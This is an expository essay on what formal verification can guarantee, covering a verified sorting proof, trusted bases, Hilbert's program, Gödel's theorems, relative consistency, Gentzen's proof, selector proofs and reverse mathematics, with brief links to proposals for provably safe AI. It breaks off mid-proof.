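# What formal verification can guarantee about advanced AI, and on which assumptions

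## Formal verification, Hilbert's program and Gödel's theorems

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. The system may be a sorting routine, a compiler, a processor design or the core of an operating system. A proof can cover every possible input, even when there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Some researchers have therefore proposed formal proof as a way to make advanced AI safe. Others object that any such proof would rest on too many unproven assumptions.

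Mathematicians had a version of this argument in the 1920s. David Hilbert wanted to prove, using only the most elementary reasoning, that all of mathematics was free from contradiction. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that this was impossible, and logicians began working out exactly which results follow from which assumptions. Their work is a useful but limited guide to thinking about guarantees for AI, because a machine acting in the world raises difficulties that arithmetic does not.

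### A verified sorting routine

Insertion sort is one of the smallest useful programs. In the notation below, `h :: t` is a list with first element h and remainder t, and `[]` is the empty list.

```
insert(x, [])     = [x]
insert(x, h :: t) = x :: h :: t         if x ≤ h
                  = h :: insert(x, t)   otherwise

sort([])     = []
sort(h :: t) = insert(h, sort(t))
```

To sort 3, 1, 2, the program sets 3 aside and sorts 1, 2, which is already in order. It then moves 3 past 1 and 2 to the end.

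The course notes *Week 9* give a complete proof that this program is correct, written in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs. The specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved, has two conditions. For every list of natural numbers, the output must be in ascending order (repeats allowed), and it must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returns the empty list meets the first and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

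The proof uses induction. A statement holds for all lists if it holds for the empty list and if its truth for any list implies its truth for every list one element longer. First, `insert(x, t)` contains exactly x and the elements of t, because the program places x somewhere and drops nothing. Second, inserting x into an ordered list leaves it ordered. If the list begins with h and x ≤ h, then x goes in front, and it is no larger than any element after it because h is no larger than the rest of the list. If x > h, then h stays in front and x is inserted into the tail. The new tail is ordered by induction, and none of its elements is smaller than h, since they are x and the elements of the old tail. Because `sort` starts with the empty list and only inserts, both conditions hold for every output.

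The theorem does not cover speed or memory use, so a routine could satisfy the specification and still be far too slow to use. *Sort*, a textbook chapter on the same program, explicitly leaves speed and memory use out of its proofs.

The proof also does not show that the specification is the right one. According to the chapter, nobody can prove that, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's mind. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A partial remedy is to write the specification in two ways and prove them equivalent. For instance, one can define "sorted" by comparing neighbours or by comparing every earlier element with every later one. Proving the two equivalent makes a mistake in either version less likely, although both could still differ from what the user wanted.

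A correctness proof can also rest on a false assumption about the machine. It may treat integers as having no upper limit, while most programming languages store them in a fixed number of bits. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described such an error in binary search, which finds an entry in an ordered array by repeatedly halving the range where the entry could be. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct, and tested it, in a well-known textbook. The program computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum above 2³¹ − 1 wraps round to a negative number, and the program fails. This happens only with arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, so the error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley's proof was correct for unbounded integers but did not hold for 32-bit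 ones. A proof that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the line that computes the midpoint.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for its result to hold in practice. For the sorting theorem, the base includes the specification, the axioms of Lean's logic, the program that checks the proof, the compiler and the processor. If the base is sound, the theorem guarantees that the output is correctly sorted.

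### Theories, proofs and two kinds of completeness

A theory is a set of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. Logicians require that a mechanical procedure can tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a rule has been used correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program called a proof checker can decide whether a given sequence is a proof, but finding a proof can be much harder.

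Three theories of the natural numbers will come up repeatedly. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, adds induction for every property its language can express. Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, or PRA, is between them in strength. It has symbols for all functions computable by a simple kind of recursion but allows induction only for statements without "for all" or "there exists".

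A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters for verification because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a checker built on one could approve a correctness proof for any program, even a faulty one. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but some consistent theories prove false statements.

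A theory is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that some interesting theories are complete, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers.

People who build verification tools use "sound" and "complete" in a different sense. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property in question, and complete if it approves every system that has it. A tool can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by approving everything. The incompleteness of arithmetic does not by itself stop a verifier from being both. For example, a tool that tries all 256 input combinations of a circuit with eight input bits is a sound and complete verifier for any property of the circuit's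 outputs.

### Hilbert's program

Mathematicians of the late nineteenth century reasoned freely about infinite collections, and by the early twentieth century this reasoning had led to contradictions in set theory. L. E. J. Brouwer, and later Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, objected to much of classical reasoning. Hilbert answered them in Hamburg in the summer of 1921, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* recounts. He proposed to put all of mathematics into axiomatic form and then prove the axioms consistent by "finitary" methods, meaning concrete, step-by-step reasoning about finite objects.

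Hilbert (1926), in *On the infinite*, took the objects of finitary reasoning to be signs, such as the strokes 1, 11, 111. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that both sides, written out, are the same row of five strokes. A claim that something exists is finitary if the search for it has a limit. Hilbert's example used the largest prime then known, a number p of 39 digits. The claim that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 is finitary because it abbreviates a long but finite statement, "either p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is, or…". Without the upper limit, the claim that some prime exceeds p looks weaker, but it refers to an endless search. General statements, such as a + 1 = 1 + a for any numeral a, are also finitary if they are read as claims about whichever numeral a person supplies. Their negations are not finitary, because "some numeral somewhere fails" also refers to an endless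 search.

Hilbert called the finitary part of mathematics "real" and the rest "ideal". He compared the ideal part to the square root of −1, which mathematicians had added to the ordinary numbers because it simplifies the laws of algebra. Ideal statements need no meaning of their own, and Hilbert required only a proof of consistency to admit them.

If ideal mathematics is consistent, every real statement it proves is true. Suppose it proved a false general statement of the real kind, such as that every number has a certain property that a calculation can check. Then some particular number would lack the property, and a calculation would show it. Ideal mathematics includes such calculations, so it would also prove that this number lacks the property, which contradicts the general statement.

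Consistency seemed provable by finitary reasoning because a formal proof is a finite row of symbols, even when its subject is infinite. To prove a system consistent, one shows that no row of symbols that follows the rules ends in the formula 1 ≠ 1. Hilbert compared this to showing that no two whole numbers have a ratio whose square is 2. A finitary proof of consistency would have reduced the trusted base for all of mathematics to reasoning about strokes. Hilbert never specified exactly what finitary reasoning includes, but the usual reading, which the philosopher William Tait defended in 1981, equates it with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA).

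### Gödel's two theorems

By 1928 Hilbert was telling an international congress that his collaborators had settled the consistency of number theory. Two years later Gödel announced the first of his theorems at a conference in Königsberg. In its modern form, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, it runs:

> Let F be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise. Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.

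The second theorem needs slightly more arithmetic and some care about how one expresses consistency:

> Let F be a consistent theory that contains PRA and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise. Let Con(F) be the sentence "no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1", built from a standard formula for provability. Then F does not prove Con(F).

Both theorems also hold for theories, such as set theory, into which the required arithmetic can be translated. The formula for provability is "standard" here if it meets three conditions. First, if F proves a statement, F also proves that the statement is provable. Second, F proves that the first condition holds. Third, F proves that whatever follows from provable statements by the basic rule of inference is provable.

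The proof depends on a code. Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. Since a machine can decide whether a given sequence is a proof of a given formula, F can settle any particular case by calculation. Write Prov(n) for "some number codes a proof in F of the formula with code n". A general construction yields a sentence G, with code ⌜G⌝, such that F proves

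G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

F proves only that G and the claim that G is unprovable in F have the same truth value, which is enough for the argument. Popular accounts go further when they paraphrase G as "I am not provable".

Suppose F proves G. Then F can check that proof by calculation, so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, F also proves ¬G, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Now suppose F is consistent and proves ¬G. Then F proves that some number codes a proof of G, though no number does. To rule this out, Gödel had to assume a little more than consistency, in effect that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that…", where a calculation can check each case. Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. If F is consistent, G is true, because it has no proof in F.

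The second theorem follows from the first half of that argument. The proof that "if F is consistent, F does not prove G" uses only elementary reasoning about numbers, which F can carry out, so F proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G. A consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(F) either.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent theory can prove that too. Gödel's second theorem damaged Hilbert's program because it also rules out consistency proofs from weaker theories. Hilbert meant finitary reasoning to be a small part of ordinary mathematics, and if the whole of F cannot prove Con(F), no part of F can. Gödel cautioned in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that there might be finitary proofs which his formal system could not express. But after about 1934 almost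 everyone accepted that PA can express all the finitary methods then in use.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen dissented, arguing that other formulas have as good a claim to express consistency and that some of them are provable. But these formulas rest on unusual notions of proof that Hilbert would probably have rejected. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) makes a related argument. It treats the consistency of PA as a series of claims, one for each possible derivation, which PA can prove in a suitable sense even though it cannot prove the single sentence Con(PA). This is compatible with Gödel's theorem and bears on what Hilbert was asking for. But it seems to offer weak reassurance, because someone who doubts PA has little reason to trust a proof in PA.

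The theorems also show that a theory can be consistent without being sound. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent produces a theory that is also consistent, because PA cannot refute the axiom, but the new theory proves a falsehood. This matters for verification because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can wrongly prove that a program will eventually finish, although by Hilbert's argument it cannot wrongly prove that a program will never reach some forbidden state.

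Gödel's theorems concern provability in one theory at a time, and a sentence that F cannot prove may be provable in another theory. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle that PA itself cannot prove. Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, judges that the original program cannot be carried out but credits it with many partial successes.

### Assurance relative to a stated base

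Gödel's theorems do not affect the sorting proof, which needs only modest arithmetic. They do imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the base of the proof has to be trusted without such a proof. Even without Gödel's theorems, the correctness of the compiler, the processor and the specification would have to be assumed. Since absolute assurance is unavailable for both reasons, the remaining question is how useful assurance relative to a stated base can be.

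In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms, as logical structures, can be subjects of proof, but programs cannot, because they run as physical causes in physical machines. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible even in theory. In an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) contrasted an absolute, conclusive guarantee with relative, inconclusive evidence. He argued that the question was how much confidence a given use requires, and that nobody could have that confidence without testing.

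Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replied that this refutes only someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models, and the theorems are useful although no one can show that the models are right. Paulson's example is seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness. Its developers still test the code that the proof takes for granted, the configurations it does not cover, and the kernel's speed. Other researchers looking for bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found them in the unverified parts. Testing alone can miss a failure that occurs on one odd input among billions. Fetzer and Paulson agree that the guarantee is conditional but disagree about how much it is worth.

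The dispute over formally verifying AI is about how much a proof would have to assume. The specification of sorting takes two lines, and nobody disputes it. A specification of safe behaviour would have to define harm, and a proof about the effects of an AI system's actions would need a world model, a mathematical description of how its outputs affect its surroundings. The second incompleteness theorem and the related Löb's theorem would also limit a system that had to certify a successor using the same logic. Advocates of provably safe AI think that people can write these assumptions down, examine them and end up taking less on trust than they otherwise would. Critics think that most of the danger lies in the assumptions themselves, where the proof doesn't help.

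## Relative consistency: trusting one theory because of another

Gödel's second theorem rules out proving a strong theory consistent from inside it or from any part of it. It leaves room for a proof that one theory is consistent provided another is. Let B be a weak base theory, usually PRA. A theory T is consistent relative to a theory S if B proves

Con(S) → Con(T).

Logicians normally prove this by describing a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction in T into a proof of a contradiction in S, and showing in B that the procedure works. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because B proves neither Con(S) nor Con(T). Anyone who already trusts S and the elementary reasoning in B can then use T without added risk of contradiction.

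Hilbert had used the method on geometry in the 1890s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a point is a pair of real numbers and a line is an equation, every axiom of geometry becomes a theorem about real numbers, so a contradiction in geometry would produce one in the theory of the reals. This left open whether the theory of the reals was itself consistent, and Hilbert's program began as an attempt to prove consistency without relying on the consistency of yet another theory.

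### From classical to intuitionistic arithmetic

Brouwer's school, the intuitionists, accepted "A or B" only when there was a way to show which one holds, and "there is an x" only when there was a way to find one. They therefore rejected the general law "A or not A". Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same axioms about numbers as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen independently showed that if HA is consistent, so is PA, even though PA proves everything HA proves and more.

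They used a translation that removes "or" (∨) and "there is" (∃) in favour of "and" (∧), "for all" (∀) and "not" (¬):

- A ∨ B becomes ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B)
- ∃x A(x) becomes ¬∀x ¬A(x)

Take the formula ∃x P(x) ∨ ¬∃x P(x), where P is a property that a calculation can check for any given number. It states that either some number has P or none does. PA proves it at once. HA does not prove it for every such P, because no general method finds out which half is true. To translate it, start from the inside. The part ∃x P(x) becomes ¬∀x ¬P(x), which we can call E, and the whole formula becomes

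¬(¬E ∧ ¬¬E).

HA proves this easily. ¬E and ¬¬E can't both hold, because one is the negation of the other and together they give a contradiction. Intuitionists accept that kind of refutation. They can accept the translated formula because, unlike the original, it doesn't imply that there is a way to tell which half is true.

The translation also works for whole proofs. HA proves the translation of every axiom of PA, and the rules of inference carry over, so whenever PA proves a formula, HA proves its translation. The equation 0 = 1 contains neither "or" nor "there is", so the translation leaves it unchanged. As Ferreira and Oliva put it, any proof of 0 = 1 in PA could be effectively converted into one in HA. So PA is consistent if HA is.

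In February 1933, Gentzen wrote to the intuitionist Arend Heyting that the result secures classical arithmetic for anyone who takes the intuitionistic position as a secure basis. He still hoped for a consistency proof of HA itself "from an even more evident position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) reproduces the letter.

### The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis

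Mathematicians really were worried about set theory. The axiom of choice asserts that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one element from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking. The continuum hypothesis asserts that no infinite set has a size strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. Gödel proved in the late 1930s that adding both to the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms (ZF) creates no contradiction unless ZF already contains one.

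Gödel's proof defines, within ZF, a narrower class of "constructible" sets. They appear in stages, and each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from what is already there. ZF proves that all its own axioms remain true if "set" means "constructible set". It also proves that the axiom of choice holds on this reading, because the stages put all the constructible sets in an order, so one can always pick the first element. A longer argument shows that the continuum hypothesis holds too. Any contradiction derived from ZF with choice and the continuum hypothesis added would therefore become, on this reading, a contradiction in ZF.

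In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that set theory with the denial of the continuum hypothesis is consistent if ZF is. The same holds for set theory with the hypothesis, yet the two theories cannot both be true. A relative consistency proof therefore justifies using an axiom but gives no evidence that the axiom is true.

### Gentzen's proof

HA is no weaker than PA in consistency strength, so the double-negation translation does little to help someone who doubts both. Gentzen's 1936 proof of PA's consistency instead used finitary reasoning plus one extra principle, induction up to ε₀.

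Ordinary induction works because every descending sequence of natural numbers must end. Ordinals extend the natural numbers while keeping this property. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω·2, ω·3, and eventually ω², ω³ and ω^ω. The ordinals below ω² have the form ω·a + b, so we can treat them as pairs (a, b) in dictionary order. Suppose a descent starts at (2, 3). It can go to (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 0), but then the first entry has to drop. The second entry can now be any natural number, so the next pair might be (1, 1000000). After at most a million more steps, the first entry has to drop again. Every such descent ends, but we cannot predict its length from where it starts.

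The ordinal ε₀ is the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below it has a finite notation built from 0, addition and powers of ω, and a simple program can determine which of two notations is larger. Induction up to ε₀ is the principle that if a property holds for a notation whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then it holds for every notation below ε₀. This is called transfinite induction, but it concerns finite strings of symbols.

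In the 1938 version of his consistency proof, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA. He then gave a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

PRA can verify the assignment and the procedure. Only the final step, that the descent must end, needs the new principle, and Gentzen applied that principle only to properties that a calculation can decide case by case. Much of what a sceptic doubts in PA is induction for statements with any number of nested "for all" and "there is" clauses. If Gentzen had allowed transfinite induction for those statements too, his base would have included all of PA, and the proof would have assumed what it was meant to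 support. With the restriction, his base and PA overlap, but neither contains the other.

Gödel's theorem implies that some step of the proof must lie outside PA, and that step is induction up to ε₀. Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA can prove induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀. It cannot prove induction up to ε₀ itself, because it could then carry out the whole argument and prove Con(PA). A smaller ordinal would not have been enough for the proof, because PA could then also have proved Con(PA).

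### A ladder of theories

These results let logicians compare theories by strength. Two theories are on the same level if each is consistent relative to the other. If S proves Con(T), then S is on a higher level, and S cannot be proved consistent relative to T. Suppose the base, which S includes, proved Con(T) → Con(S). Then S would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if S is consistent. In the table, each level is strong enough to prove the consistency of the one listed above it.

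| Theories | What they allow |
|---|---|
| PRA | Induction for statements without "for all" or "there is" |
| PA, HA | Induction for every statement of arithmetic |
| Second-order arithmetic | Arbitrary sets of natural numbers, and so most of the theory of real numbers |
| ZF, with or without the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis | Sets of sets, without limit |
| ZF with choice and large cardinal axioms | Infinite sets too large for ZF to prove they exist |

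There are many levels in between, and adding Con(T) to a theory T always moves it up a small step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, large cardinal axioms are the standard way to reach higher levels. Logicians can construct theories that cannot be ranked in a single order of consistency strength, but the theories that mathematicians have studied for other reasons mostly seem to fit into one, and nobody has fully explained why. Logicians are still working out the upper end of the hierarchy. *Large infinities and definable sets* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2026) discusses newly identified kinds of infinity that reveal a tension between the large cardinal axioms and forms of the axiom of choice.

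A theory higher on this ladder proves more theorems and carries more risk of contradiction. The theories behind the proof assistants that engineers use are on the ladder too.

### Prohibitions and promises

If we know only that a theory is consistent, what we may believe about a program from a proof in that theory depends on the form of the theorem.

A prohibition has the form "for every n, the program is not in a forbidden state at step n", and a calculation can check it for any particular n. By Hilbert's argument in the previous section, a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove a false statement of this form, because it would also prove the counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version, in which a finitary theory that proves Con(T) also proves any prohibition that T proves. The same reasoning works with relative consistency. Suppose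 an engineer proves in set theory with the continuum hypothesis that a controller never opens two valves at once. A colleague who thinks the hypothesis is false can still rely on the result if they believe ZF is consistent.

Consistency is not enough for promises, which have the form "the program eventually responds", because a consistent theory can prove a false one. Suppose a program receives a request, searches the numbers 0, 1, 2, … for one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and answers only if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never answers. But the theory from the previous section, PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), is also consistent if PA is. It proves that the program will answer, because by the added axiom such a number exists.

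For each particular n, the theory also proves that n is not the number in question. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, explains why these claims are compatible in any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the separate denials, which are not enough to contradict the claim that some number works. Some interpretations make all the axioms true, but in those the "number" that codes the contradiction comes after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a program that answers only at such a step never answers when it is actually run.

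Trusting a promise therefore requires assuming that the theory is sound for statements of this form, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Consistency is enough if the engineer can prove a deadline. "The program responds to every request within 1,000 steps" is a prohibition, because it rules out 1,000 steps passing without a response, and a calculation can check each case. Users usually want a deadline anyway, since without one the program could take a billion years to respond and still meet the specification.

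No one would build a verifier on PA plus the denial of PA's consistency, and most mathematicians believe that everything PA proves is true. But the difference between consistency and truth matters when the only argument for an axiom is that adding it introduces no contradiction. Some reductions of one theory to another establish more than relative consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when proof theorists use their usual methods to show that two theories are equally strong, the theories also prove the same statements of the form "for every request there is a response". This is called a conservation result.

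### How much a relative proof is worth

Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman turned results like these into a research program. They proposed to take theories one at a time, rather than all of mathematics at once as Hilbert had, and ask which weaker or more constructive theory could replace each one and for which class of statements, with the reduction itself proved by finitary means. *Hilbert's program relativized* (Feferman 1988) surveys the results and organises them by the philosophical aim each one serves. Some philosophers think this program is too far from what Hilbert wanted to carry his name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*.

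A more damaging objection is that the base is no more certain than the theory it supports. Gentzen called induction up to ε₀ "indisputable", and the logician Gaisi Takeuti later defended it with thought experiments about descending sequences, much like the one with pairs above but repeated for higher and higher powers of ω. Someone who doubts PA may well doubt those experiments too. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson, one such doubter, announced a proof that PA, and even a fragment of PRA, is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found the error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but went on calling the consistency of PA an open problem. Gentzen's proof assumes too much to persuade a doubter like Nelson. The objection is more serious for stronger theories, which need larger ordinals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive arguments for these ordinals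 become harder to give, and their philosophical significance becomes more questionable.

The objection seems right about certainty, but it overlooks how a relative consistency proof changes what we have to trust. Gentzen replaced infinitely many induction axioms, about statements of unlimited complexity, with a single principle about comparing finite notations. That principle might be wrong, but critics now know exactly what to challenge. Someone who trusts the base theory more, as Heyting trusted HA more than PA, also gains real confidence from such a proof.

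Michael Detlefsen, by contrast, defended Hilbert's original aim. Besides making the argument about the formula Con(F) described in the previous section, he answered Craig Smorynski, who argued that Gödel's first theorem was already enough to defeat that aim. Smorynski's reason was that the sentence G is a general statement of the real, checkable kind, and ideal mathematics can prove it while the formal theory of real mathematics cannot, a result Hilbert had meant to exclude. Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that ideal mathematics never contradict real mathematics, and that it may prove additional real statements as long as they are true. This is also a reasonable standard for a verification tool, since there is no harm in a tool proving a true prohibition that simpler methods cannot. But the second theorem remains an obstacle, because someone still has to show that the ideal theory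 is free of contradiction.

The most recent challenge is the logician Sergei Artemov's argument that PA can prove its own consistency one derivation at a time. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues this using a "selector proof". It consists of a computable function, the selector, that takes a derivation D and returns a PA proof that D does not end in a contradiction, together with a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

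Artemov's selector checks how complex the formulas in D are. PA cannot define truth for all its own formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. The selector picks a level high enough for D and writes out a proof that every line of D is true by that level's definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true, D does not end in it. No single level is high enough for every derivation, so the separate proofs do not combine into one proof of Con(PA). In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Con(PA) is too strong a statement of consistency, because its "for all" also covers non-standard "numbers", which come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on and code no real derivation. He concludes that there is no logical barrier to AI systems verifying themselves.

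In an early reply, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck considered the claim that a theory T proves, for each n, that n does not code a contradiction in T. A weak fragment of PA proves this claim about every theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, even PA with the axiom 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it can prove each case by calculation, and if T is inconsistent, it proves everything. Grobner turns the same two cases into an explicit selector and extends the result to ZF.

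Artemov answered Heck that this was not his proposal. In the 2026 paper he calls such selectors gerrymandered and accepts only those that come from an informal proof that would fail if the theory were inconsistent. He adds, fairly, that the standard view also needs an informal judgement, because a logician has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's provable alternative does not. Heck had already objected that Artemov's argument is just an informal proof of the weak claim. Even with Artemov's restriction on selectors, the argument depends entirely on the informal proof, which uses induction on statements of unlimited complexity, and that is what a sceptic about PA doubts.

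Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, remains neutral in the dispute and proves a theorem that explains much of it. PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). Without Artemov's filter, selector proofs of consistency are therefore relative consistency proofs. When W is PA itself, PA need only prove the trivial statement Con(PA) → Con(PA). With other choices of W, logicians have used the method to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is. The method cannot do this for PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed. If it could, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and the larger theory, which has Con(PA) as an axiom, would then prove its own consistency.

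## How much can be proved from a weak base

Conservation is a stronger relation between two theories than relative consistency. A theory S is conservative over a weaker theory T, for some class of statements, if T proves every statement in that class that S proves. Someone who trusts only T can then work in S, where proofs are often easier to find, and accept every conclusion in the class, because T also proves it.

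From the mid-1920s, Hilbert wanted this for all of mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024). He compared finitary statements to observations in physics, and ideal mathematics to a physical theory whose general laws experiments can test only in particular cases. Mathematicians could use ideal methods freely if finitary reasoning could also prove every finitary statement those methods proved.

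Gödel's theorem shows that the plan fails in that generality, because PA proves the finitary statement Con(PRA) and PRA does not. But a large part of infinitary mathematics still turned out to be conservative over PRA.

### Tait's thesis

PRA has symbols for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before each loop starts. Multiplication is repeated addition and exponentiation is repeated multiplication, so both are primitive recursive. In 1981, Tait argued that the finitary functions are exactly the primitive recursive ones, and that the finitary theorems are exactly the general, checkable statements that PRA proves.

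The main test case is a function that Wilhelm Ackermann discovered in 1928 and others later simplified:

```
A(0, x)         = x + 1
A(i + 1, 0)     = A(i, 1)
A(i + 1, x + 1) = A(i, A(i + 1, x))
```

For i = 1, 2 and 3, the values are x + 2, 2x + 3 and 2^(x+3) − 3. For i = 4, the first three values are 13, 65533 and 2^65536 − 3, the last of which has 19,729 digits. The function is primitive recursive for each fixed i, but when i is also an input, it outgrows every primitive recursive function. The calculation always ends because each call either lowers i or keeps i the same and lowers x, so the pairs (i, x) descend in dictionary order, like those in the previous section.

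Georg Kreisel thought that Hilbert had accepted this function as finitary, and that finitary reasoning extends as far as PA. Tait replied that Kreisel had misread Hilbert. Richard Zach later concluded that Hilbert's finitism stopped at primitive recursion in the early 1920s, but that Hilbert and especially his collaborator Paul Bernays probably accepted more afterwards. *Finitism = PRA?* (Schirn and Niebergall, 2005) calls Tait's thesis about functions disputable and his thesis about theorems untenable. Other critics think that PRA already allows too much. Only this last objection threatens the results below, because anyone who counts more than PRA as finitary can still accept whatever reduces to PRA.

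### Which axioms a theorem needs

To find out how much mathematics reduces to PRA, logicians had to know which axioms each theorem requires. Harvey Friedman set out a method for this, now known as reverse mathematics, at a congress in Vancouver in 1974. After proving a theorem from an axiom, logicians also try to prove the axiom from the theorem, using a base theory too weak to prove either. Geometry has an old example. Given Euclid's other axioms, the parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem imply each other, so nobody can prove the theorem without assuming something equally strong.

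Reverse mathematics uses the language of second-order arithmetic, which refers only to natural numbers and sets of them. It can still describe other mathematical objects by encoding them. A pair of natural numbers can stand for an integer, a pair of integers for a fraction, and a sequence of fractions for a real number. The nth term of that sequence must be within 2^−n of every later term.

Simpson and his students classified hundreds of theorems in the 1980s and 1990s. Many are provable in the base theory, RCA₀, or equivalent over RCA₀ to the main axiom of one of four stronger systems.

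| System | Sets it provides | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Sets that a program can decide | The intermediate value theorem |
| WKL₀ | A path through every infinite binary tree | The Heine–Borel theorem; Brouwer's fixed-point theorem; Peano's theorem that certain differential equations have solutions |
| ACA₀ | Sets definable by formulas that quantify over numbers but not over sets | Every bounded sequence of reals has a least upper bound; every countable vector space has a basis |
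| ATR₀ | Sets obtained by repeating such definitions along any countable ordering without endless descents | Of any two such orderings, one matches an initial part of the other |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Sets definable with one "for all sets" | Every closed set of reals is a countable set together with a closed set that has no isolated points |

The subscript 0 means the system restricts induction. RCA₀ and WKL₀ allow it only for statements of the form "there is a number such that…", where a calculation can check each case.

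### Calibrating the Heine–Borel theorem

The characteristic axiom of WKL₀, weak König's lemma, is about trees of finite strings of 0s and 1s. If a string belongs to the tree, so does every shorter string that it begins with. The lemma states that every such infinite tree has an infinite path, an endless sequence whose beginnings all belong to the tree. This is easy to prove, since one can start from the empty string and keep moving to an extension with infinitely many strings beyond it. But no program can always determine which extension that is, and Stephen Kleene constructed a computable infinite tree with no computable path. The axioms of RCA₀ remain true if only computable sets exist, so RCA₀ cannot prove the lemma.

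The Heine–Borel theorem states that if a sequence of open intervals covers every real number from 0 to 1, finitely many of those intervals cover them all. Tanaka (2025), in *Logic and Foundations*, codes each interval by its two rational endpoints, so an infinite cover is just a set of numbers.

To prove the theorem from the lemma, let I₀, I₁, I₂, … cover [0, 1], and suppose that no finite number of them does.

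1. Halve [0, 1] repeatedly, writing 0 for a left half and 1 for a right half. A string of length k then names a piece of length 2^−k. For example, 01 names the piece from 1/4 to 1/2.
2. Put a string of length k in the tree if its piece does not fit inside any single interval among I₀, …, I_k. A program can check this by comparing fractions. If a piece fits, so do the smaller pieces within it, so the strings do form a tree.
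3. For every k, at least one piece of length 2^−k fits in none of I₀, …, I_k, since otherwise those intervals would cover [0, 1]. The tree is therefore infinite.
4. By weak König's lemma, the tree has an infinite path. The pieces along it shrink towards a single real number x.
5. Some interval I_n contains x. Far enough along the path, the pieces are small enough to fit inside I_n, so their strings are not in the tree after all, which is a contradiction.

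The reversal assumes the theorem and proves the lemma from it. Let T be a tree with no infinite path. We need to show that T is finite.

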